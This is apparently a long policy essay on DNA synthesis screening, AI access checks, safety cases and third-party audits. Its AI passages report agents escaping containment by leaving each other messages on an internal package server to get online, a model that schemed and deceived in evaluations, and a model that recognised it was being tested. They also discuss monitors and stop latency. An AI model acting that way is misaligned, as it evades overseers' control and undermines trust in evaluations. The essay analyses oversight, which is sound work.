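The organisation came later. According to NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science (IBBIS)*, the case for a new body was that 94% of countries had no national oversight of biological research that could be misused. Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, argued for such a body in an article with Jaime Yassif of NTI and others. NTI appointed Piers Millett as the first executive director of IBBIS and launched it in Munich on 15 February 2024 (NTI, 2024). Its headquarters are in Geneva, and it hosts the software in Switzerland so that suppliers won't associate the software with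 any one country's system. The whole process took more than five years, which is a long time for AI.

Philanthropists paid for much of this. NTI supported the project until IBBIS could operate independently, and Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* recommended IBBIS to donors. IBBIS also hosts the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, where suppliers and scientists try to agree on which sequences deserve concern. Member companies pay part of the consortium's costs. Manifund's *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* (2026) asks donors for up to $75,000 more, partly as a reserve in case members pay late. A founder who plans to rely on industry dues will probably need a similar reserve.

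It is harder to find out who adopted the tool. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025) names one user, CATALOG, which isn't a typical supplier because it stores data in DNA. IBBIS doesn't appear to have published a count of users and may not know the number, because a company can run free software without telling anyone.

The founders did help solve the problem they had named. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that no supplier can now credibly call checking sequences too expensive. But a low price doesn't give a company a reason to use screening software, and the software does little to reduce the cost of checking customers.

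### How much of the market screens, and who pays

Companies with about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes screen their orders, according to the most common estimate, which comes from the companies themselves. The consortium's five founders used it in their 2009 announcement, which Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009) reproduces, and NTI repeated it about a decade later, citing the consortium's protocol. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. They had to demonstrate their screening when they joined, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that nobody was required to test them again.

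Counting companies instead of capacity gives a much lower figure. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. Both figures could be right, because large companies make much of the DNA and some suppliers screen without advertising it. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers told IBBIS that their suppliers did little or no screening. Tests have repeatedly found that some companies that screen still let through orders they should have stopped.

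The IFP strategy, written by staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening, calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. In its model, a would-be attacker may give up, get caught, or try again. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made little difference, but the benefits grew quickly above 50 or 60%. These percentages depend on guesses about how attackers and the police behave, so the general pattern is more useful than the thresholds.

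They compare screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars those were. But LoJack led police to the thief, whereas a supplier that only refuses an order leaves the customer free. For screening to deter people in the same way, suppliers have to report suspicious customers and somebody has to investigate them.

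Companies that screen orders and customers pay for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) calls this a collective action problem, since rivals that skip the checks can offer lower prices and faster delivery. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene typically costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7 to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check would add less than 2%. Cheaper checks make it easier for companies to screen, but rivals that skip them still save money.

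Screening seems to be worth the cost for society as a whole. A British analysis cited by IFP estimated that each £1 spent on mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits from preventing pandemics. Unusually, many of the companies want a law requiring it, because their rivals would then have to pay for screening too. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials also called for a law in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

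### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that print it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to supervise what their staff buy.

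The 2024 framework accepted suppliers' own word that they screened, so independent testing is an improvement. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the Stanford biologist Drew Endy welcomed the change but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, a limit it shares with the NIH guidelines of 1976. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the private market. The House bill dates only from 31 August and was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

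| Place | Legal position | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, phased in until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and suppliers that want their business |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
| Britain | Official guidance since October 2024 | Nobody |
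| New Zealand | Bill stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms | Private suppliers, if it passes |
| China | No national rule | Nobody, although some large suppliers belong to the consortium |

American rules can affect suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) puts the American share of the world's purchases at 30 to 40%, which is too much for most large suppliers to ignore. The IFP strategy cites a conversation with a German supplier that had bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. A large buyer that insists on screening can therefore achieve some of what an international treaty would.

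### Checking who rents computers and who uses models

In AI, two kinds of company take orders from customers much as a DNA supplier does. Cloud companies rent out the computing power needed to train and run models, and developers sell access to models they run on their own systems.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few organisations own that many. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies verify customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule under which American cloud companies would identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with hacking. The department hadn't finished the rule when the administration changed a year later.

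A cloud company learns less from an order than a DNA supplier does. A DNA sequence shows whether a customer wants part of a dangerous virus or a harmless fluorescent protein, but the same chips can train a weather model or a hacking tool. Cloud companies promise not to look at what customers are running. They can see who is paying, how many chips the customer wants and for how long, so their checks are mostly useful for very large orders. Someone who only wants to misuse an existing model needs far less computing power and would look like any other customer.

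Developers can screen both customers and requests. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government identity document before letting them use some of its most advanced models in their own software. In May 2025 Anthropic began running filters on its most capable model to block requests that could help someone make biological weapons, with exemptions for customers it had vetted.

AI developers receive too many requests to rely on human reviewers as the DNA industry does. If a developer received a billion messages a day and its filter wrongly blocked one in 10,000, it would make 100,000 mistakes a day, many of them affecting students or doctors. No team of experts could review them all. A more workable arrangement is to give the public a filtered model and vet the much smaller number of people, such as vaccine researchers, who need the dangerous abilities for legitimate work.

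Each developer and each DNA supplier now has to decide for itself whether an applicant is a real vaccine researcher. IFP proposes a shared credential that would let scientists prove who they are once and use the result with both. Sentinel Bio is already supporting work on it. Zakaria and colleagues describe a related idea called "Know Your Scientist", which borrows from banks' checks against money laundering. A founder could test the credential with one developer, one DNA supplier and fifty volunteers to see whether either company drops any of its own checks, since otherwise the credential would only add paperwork.

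A shared service could also detect when a customer refused by one company applies to another. Companies may not want to reveal their customers to rivals, but DNA screening offers a partial solution. SecureDNA, a free system that began at MIT, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, so the customer's designs stay secret. Similar cryptography could let two AI developers learn that they had banned the same customer without either handing over its list.

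If several companies rely on one screening service, a mistaken refusal could shut a scientist out of all of them. When the American government wrote its 2010 guidance, it rejected a suggestion that refused customers should have a right to appeal, because companies could already turn down orders for many reasons. That was defensible when the customer could go to another supplier, but a shared service would need an appeals process from the start.

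### Models that anyone can download

None of this works once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. Users can run the model without a company that could refuse their requests, and they can remove any filter that came with it. A website that hosts the model can require a name before the first download, but people can then pass copies to one another. Checks on access to a closed model therefore help only until a downloadable model can do the same dangerous things.

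DNA suppliers face a milder version of this problem, because laboratories can now buy machines that print DNA on site. The new American policy requires these machines to refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. This is feasible because a manufacturer builds and sells each machine. The owner of an ordinary computer can change the software it runs, so a published model can't enforce a check in the same way.

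Nobody can reliably control a downloadable model once its developer has published it, so screening then has to focus on the other things a person would need to cause harm. An attack with an engineered virus usually requires synthetic DNA, so screening DNA orders can still stop someone who got help from such a model. Hacking has no equivalent item to screen, because a hacker may need only a computer and an internet connection.

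In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) write for Sentinel Bio that technical advances could make DNA screening less robust than they had hoped, and that they would then give it lower priority. Sentinel Bio has started a second programme on other points in the supply chain, including contract laboratories and collections of live pathogens. It also knows of nobody who works full-time on securing DNA-printing machines, and is looking for someone to do it.

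## Written safety arguments before operation

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company that wants to run the system writes the safety case before operation begins, and someone else decides whether to accept it. An AI developer can adopt safety cases without waiting for someone to found a new institution, for a new law or for its rivals to act.

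### A safety case for a dough mixer

Suppose a bakery wants to install a large dough mixer whose blade could break an arm. Its safety case might run as follows.

- **Claim:** The blade will not injure anyone during normal mixing.
- **Argument:** Opening the lid cuts the power through two separate switches, so the blade stops even if one switch fails. It stops faster than a hand can reach it.
- **Evidence:** The maker opened the lid 10,000 times with the mixer running. The power went off every time, and the blade stopped within 0.4 seconds.
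- **Stated limits:** The case covers trained adults in a bakery that tests both switches weekly. It doesn't cover cleaning, when staff take the lid off and must unplug the machine.

Someone who knows bakeries would ask whether flour dust can jam both switches at once. If it can, the second switch adds little protection, and tests in a clean workshop wouldn't have revealed the problem. Writing the argument down lets a reader find the step that might be wrong.

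A checklist covers only whether particular precautions are present, while a safety case has to include an argument that they are enough. This mixer has a lid, two switches and a warning label, so it would pass a checklist whether or not there was dust.

A numerical risk estimate is also different from a safety case. The usual method is probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace what else would have to fail, and combine the probabilities. If each switch fails once in 1,000 openings and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million openings. A bakery that opens the lid 12,500 times a year would expect a double failure about once in 80 years. But if flour jams both switches once in 10,000 openings, the bakery should expect more than one double failure a year. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether the switches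 fail independently. A safety case can use such an estimate as evidence, but it also has to justify the assumptions behind it.

Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the first full assessment of this kind for nuclear plants, which was done for the American regulator and came out in 1975. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe break that engineers had worried about most. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later fitted this pattern. However, a review in 1978 concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The method seems better for identifying which dangers deserve attention than for measuring exactly how large they are.

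### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

Britain began licensing commercial reactors after a fire at its Windscale nuclear site in 1957. The inspectors expected each operator to show that its own design was safe, and did not write detailed rules for every part of a plant. This suited Britain, whose reactors were unlike most others. Operators must now have a safety case for every stage from construction to dismantling, and they review it thoroughly about every ten years. The regulator's specialists question the case and can refuse permission to proceed.

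The offshore oil industry adopted written safety arguments after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, day-shift workers on the North Sea platform removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a plate that wasn't tight. The night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Leaking gas exploded, the fire burst the pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms, and 167 people died.

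Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that government inspections of the platform had been superficial. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case for each installation. He also wanted the Health and Safety Executive to take over enforcement from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for oil production as well. Under regulations made in 1992, an installation could no longer operate unless the executive had accepted its safety case.

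The evidence that requiring written safety arguments reduced accidents is weak. British waters haven't had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but such disasters are rare. If they happened once in 20 years on average, there would be about a 15% chance of having none in the 38 years since 1988. Britain also changed the regulator and required emergency valves on pipelines at about the same time, so any improvement could have several causes. American nuclear plants and airliners became much safer too, mostly under detailed rules.

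Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, reviewed the literature on safety cases in 2011 and found plenty of opinion and advice on writing them but hardly any data on whether they worked. She also worried that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook contrary evidence.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft dating from the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was overflowed fuel reaching a very hot pipe, in a bay with no system for putting out fires. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

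When fire destroyed the Nimrod, it had had a completed safety case for about 18 months. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two stages. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* recounts that BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately didn't tell its customer how many it had left that way. One of them was the fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft. A team at the Ministry of Defence then rated that hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

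This had several causes. Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The ministry was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and it gave the project to a fairly junior person whom it supervised too little. Hardly anyone who flew or repaired the aircraft took part. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that few people at the Nimrod's home base even knew the safety case existed.

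He also points out that Cullen had heard similar complaints years earlier, during the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash in London. Railway companies had hired consultants to write their safety cases. One witness, a former railway inspector, said auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and rarely asked whether the safety case was any good.

Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases. He concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the crash. But he proposed calling them "risk cases", so that writers would start by looking for dangers instead of assuming safety. The armed forces would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one short, readable case, kept up to date for as long as that type flew.

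Haddon-Cave also wanted someone independent to enforce the rules. Defence Equipment & Support, part of the Ministry of Defence, counts the creation of an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, among his review's most important results. A regulator can insist that somebody reads the documents, but people also have to feel free to object to them. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes a culture at the ministry that rewarded conformity over awkward questions.

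### How AI developers took up the idea

Frontier developers began publishing safety policies in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by the end of 2025. In most of these policies, the developer promises what it will do if a model gains a dangerous ability. A safety case has to go further and argue that a particular model, with its actual safeguards, is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains how to build one from a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, much like the safety case for the mixer.

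Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument a developer could make:

- the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe,
- it is capable, but the controls around it would stop it,
- it is capable and could get past the controls, but it can be trusted not to try, or
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

The first argument is the easiest to support, because a developer can test whether the model fails at dangerous tasks. But it stops working as models improve. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that its best model is too weak for dangerous hacking.

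Britain's AI Security Institute has worked on the harder arguments as well as the easy one. In 2024 its researchers helped write a template for arguing that a model can't give hackers much help. In early 2025 they and outside colleagues sketched a case of the second kind, for a company that wants to use an AI agent internally and claims that the agent won't leak secret data. A team of testers deliberately builds agents that try to leak data in a copy of the company's systems, and measures how often they succeed. The argument then depends on three further claims:

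1. The testers' agents are at least as good at leaking data as the real one would be if it tried.
2. The controls work as well in the company's real systems as in the copy.
3. The company's estimate of the remaining risk leaves a margin for what it doesn't know.

A critic can attack each of these separately, which makes the sketch more useful than a general assurance that the agent is well controlled. But the institute has no power to require such a case.

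Other developers have tried parts of the method. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework has called for a safety case review before the company releases a model with certain dangerous abilities or uses one widely internally. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report arguing that one of its models posed a very low risk of sabotaging the company's work, and METR reviewed the report.

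OpenAI went further after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company slowed its training in August, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and stopped training its most capable models altogether on 20 September after another escape. It published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* eight days later, while that training was still paused. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure OpenAI is introducing for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error:

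1. Before a training run starts or continues, the team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the chief scientist and the head of safety. Any one of them can veto the run.
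4. If somebody later finds a problem that could undermine the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI begins a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent is a good answer to Leveson's worry, and the plan for pausing means the safety case can't be written and then ignored, as the Nimrod's was. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. A model can gain unexpected abilities during the training that the safety case is meant to justify.

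In November OpenAI described its wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research, because it can't yet count on a model's good behaviour alone. Once staff use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages, so its behaviour matters more.

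One of OpenAI's figures shows why a safety case needs a careful reader. The company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In the September escape, monitoring caught the model within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the job. Most of that delay came before the order to stop, so the 35-second figure would not include it. Jobs now stop automatically when OpenAI's monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which should help provided the monitors detect it. A reader should ask how long the whole process takes, from the first forbidden action to the last.

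### How much risk is acceptable?

Özcan finds in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly decide what counts as safe enough for nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, while AI companies mostly decide this for themselves.

| Field | Threshold | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear sites | Chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people: no more than 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally 1 in 10 million | The nuclear regulator |
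| American reactors | Chance of serious damage to the core: about 1 in 10,000 a year | The nuclear regulator |
| Airliners | Chance of any one failure that would destroy the aircraft: about 1 in a billion per flight hour | Aviation regulators |
| OpenAI's models | Whether a model has a "High" or "Critical" dangerous ability | OpenAI |

The British figures are guidance for inspectors. Operators that meet them must still keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

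Regulators derived the aviation figure from past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators therefore wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that roughly 100 different failures could destroy an airliner and divided the allowance equally among them, which set the limit for each at one in a billion flight hours.

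OpenAI's thresholds, by contrast, are based on what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, when a model reaches a threshold, the company must ensure that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Neither the threshold nor that phrase specifies a probability. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI defines a systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Those numbers describe the size of an accident without establishing whether a 1% chance of one would be acceptable.

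AI developers have a reasonable excuse for leaving probabilities out of their safety arguments. Nobody has decades of accident records for frontier models, and hackers choose their targets, so attacks aren't random like equipment failures. Aviation regulators have a similar difficulty with software, because a programming mistake isn't a random breakdown with a known rate. They require more rigorous development and testing when a mistake would have worse consequences, and don't ask for a failure probability for the code.

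*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends this system of documentation and outside checks as a model for AI. The system may be hard to copy in full, because nobody can trace the billions of numbers inside a trained model back to written requirements, as aviation engineers can with each part of a program.

On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted developers to agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI did not specify the exact thresholds. A founder could draft some and publish the reasoning behind them, but a government would have more right than a developer or a charity to decide how much danger the public should accept.

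### The missing critic

A British nuclear operator's safety case goes through reviewers inside the company who didn't write it, then a safety committee, and then the regulator. In AI, most reviewers work for the developer. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders makes recommendations, senior management can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Europe's voluntary code asks developers to send the EU's AI Office a report justifying a model's risks by the time they release it, but that is too late to prevent an accident during training.

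In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research groups would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They will be able to check much of the evidence a safety case relies on. But nobody outside the company appears to have the regular job of reading the whole safety case before a training run, looking for flaws in it, and getting an answer to each objection.

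Employees can do part of this job, but their written dissent isn't worth much if they are worried about being fired. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly or work with outside experts. This is one side of a dispute. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also left around that time and called for AI companies to run like nuclear plants.

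A founder could assemble a small, donor-funded group of professional critics with experience in security, machine learning and older safety-critical industries. The critics would talk to the engineers who run the training as well as the people who wrote the safety case, since crews and mechanics were the people the writers of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case most needed to ask. After each review, the group would publish how many serious objections the developer had left unanswered, without revealing the developer's secrets.

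The group could test itself before approaching a developer. Someone would write a realistic safety case and plant ten faults in it, such as a test run on an older model or a hazard listed but never resolved. If the group found only two of the faults, a developer would be right to ignore its criticism.

The July escape would make a good second exercise. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart and off the internet, but the agents could write files to an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it to leave each other messages and then to get online. The critics would receive a description of the test environment as it was in June, along with the claim that it was sealed. Critics who hadn't followed the news would be best, since anyone who already knows about the server can easily spot the flaw.

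## Outside auditors, certifiers and insurers

How far a safety case can be trusted depends on who checks its evidence, and in many industries outside firms are paid to do this. In a third-party audit, a body other than the company or its regulator examines the company's safety claims. Certification is a simpler verdict that a product or company meets a published standard. Accreditation is a check of whether an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. Underwriting is an insurer's decision about whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions.

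All four depend on one another. Suppose an insurer wants to charge less for buildings with safe lifts. It needs a standard that defines a safe lift, or it will have to argue with every owner. The standard needs tests, such as overloading the lift by a quarter and seeing whether the brake holds, so that two inspectors get the same answer. The tests are useless if the inspector can't do them properly or takes the owner's word for the result. The insurer would then pay for accidents in lifts that had supposedly passed, and would soon stop offering the discount.

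### Boilers and electric wiring

In April 1865 boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. Factory boilers exploded often too. A group of engineers and manufacturers in Hartford, Connecticut, had been meeting since 1857 to discuss the causes, and they thought regular inspection could prevent most explosions. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

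An association in Manchester had inspected boilers for English factory owners since the 1850s, but some of its leaders feared that insurance would make owners careless. Hartford's founders sold inspection and insurance together. The company covered a boiler only after an inspector had examined it, and an inspector then came back regularly. If the inspector missed a crack and the boiler exploded, the company paid for the damage, so it had a strong reason to hire good inspectors. For much of its history, the company spent more on inspection than on claims.

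Hartford's early customers were factory owners, who got an engineer's advice along with their insurance. The company also listed explosions from around the country in its magazine, *The Locomotive*. This gave it a record of losses, which an insurer needs to set prices.

Yet explosions became more common nationally. By one common count, there were at least 1,300 a year by about 1910, more than 40 years after the company opened. The number of boilers had grown enormously, and many owners bought neither inspection nor insurance. Inspectors also couldn't find every defect. In March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The boiler had cracked inside an overlapping seam, where an inspector couldn't see the damage, so the remedy was to change how boilers were built.

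Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and then wrote construction rules. Other states wrote different rules, so a boiler could be legal in one state and illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers formed a committee in 1911 and issued a single boiler code in 1915, which states gradually wrote into law. In 1919 state inspectors founded a national board to examine and commission the people who check boilers, many of whom work for insurers. By then, more than 50 years had passed since the first boiler insurer was founded.

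Boiler explosions later became rare, even though steam pressures rose. Nobody can say how much of the decline was due to the code, because steel and welding also improved and factories replaced steam engines with electric motors. But the rise in explosions before 1910 is a good reason to doubt that voluntary insurance would have been enough.

Electrical testing developed faster because insurers wanted it from the start. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago around the time of the 1893 World's Fair to inspect wiring. The city's fire insurers were worried about electric lighting and had no reliable way to tell safe equipment from dangerous. In 1894, with their money and about $350 of apparatus, Merrill opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It first tested a fireproof insulating material.

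The laboratory later published standards, let manufacturers put its label on products that passed, and sent inspectors to their factories to check that later products matched the sample. Manufacturers' fees gradually replaced the insurers' money. Electrical fires have many causes, and there seems to be no good estimate of how many the laboratory prevented. But the laboratory showed that a tester can take money from manufacturers and keep its reputation for a long time. One likely reason is that insurers and building inspectors relied on the label and would have noticed if it had become unreliable.

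### When the examined company pays

Credit-rating agencies had less demanding users. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy the ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. Regulators also barred many institutions from holding bonds without a good rating, so borrowers needed ratings whether or not investors believed them.

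Before 2008, banks that bundled home loans into securities could take their business to whichever agency would rate the securities highest. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating that year.

Bad models were also to blame. The agencies underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide at once, and an honest rater could have made the same mistake. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest the payments mattered. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The other compared an agency that borrowers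 paid with one that investors paid. Their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

In 2010 Congress considered having a public board assign a credit rating agency to each new security. Instead, it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a more extreme case, because some of the people checking the aircraft were Boeing employees. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down automatically and that relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

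A House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Several of the authorised employees knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA a say in choosing these employees and made it illegal to interfere with their work. The law still let the FAA delegate work to them, because the agency needed the help.

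### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this weakness comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the air and water. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

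A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them. The state regulator thought the reports were useless and barely looked at them.

Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random for four changes:

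1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't choose another.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 that the other plants reported paying, and it was enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

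The researchers also had the colleges check some of the plants that kept the old system. At those plants, 29% of ordinary audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of reported readings fell just below it. For particulates, *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the law but ordinary audits caught only 7%.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring better people. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop was at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations.

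The researchers made all the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. They think the changes support each other. For example, a higher fee without repeat measurements would just give a dishonest auditor more money. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. The regulator's guidelines require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The change took more than two years after approval, even with good evidence and a willing regulator.

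### Who audits AI developers

No government accredits auditors of frontier AI. The best-known evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, are small organisations that work at developers' invitation. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that such groups depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and that adequate tests for declaring a model safe don't exist yet.

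These evaluators have already found serious problems. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, because it schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic published that advice and changed the model before release. But evaluators usually get access to a model for days or weeks, shortly before release, and seldom see how the company trained it. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI shared some of the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report.

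A model can also notice that it is being tested. In early 2026 Apollo did not complete a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because the model remarked so often that it seemed to be in a test. Its good behaviour was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave outside one. The operators of the plants in Gujarat had a cruder version of this advantage, since they knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their cleaning equipment for the day.

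METR is funded mainly by donations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though developers can still stop inviting it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, also depends on donors. AVERI works on standards for audits but doesn't conduct them. It has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is roughly what the best evaluators can offer now, and the highest would be strong enough for rival countries to rely on.

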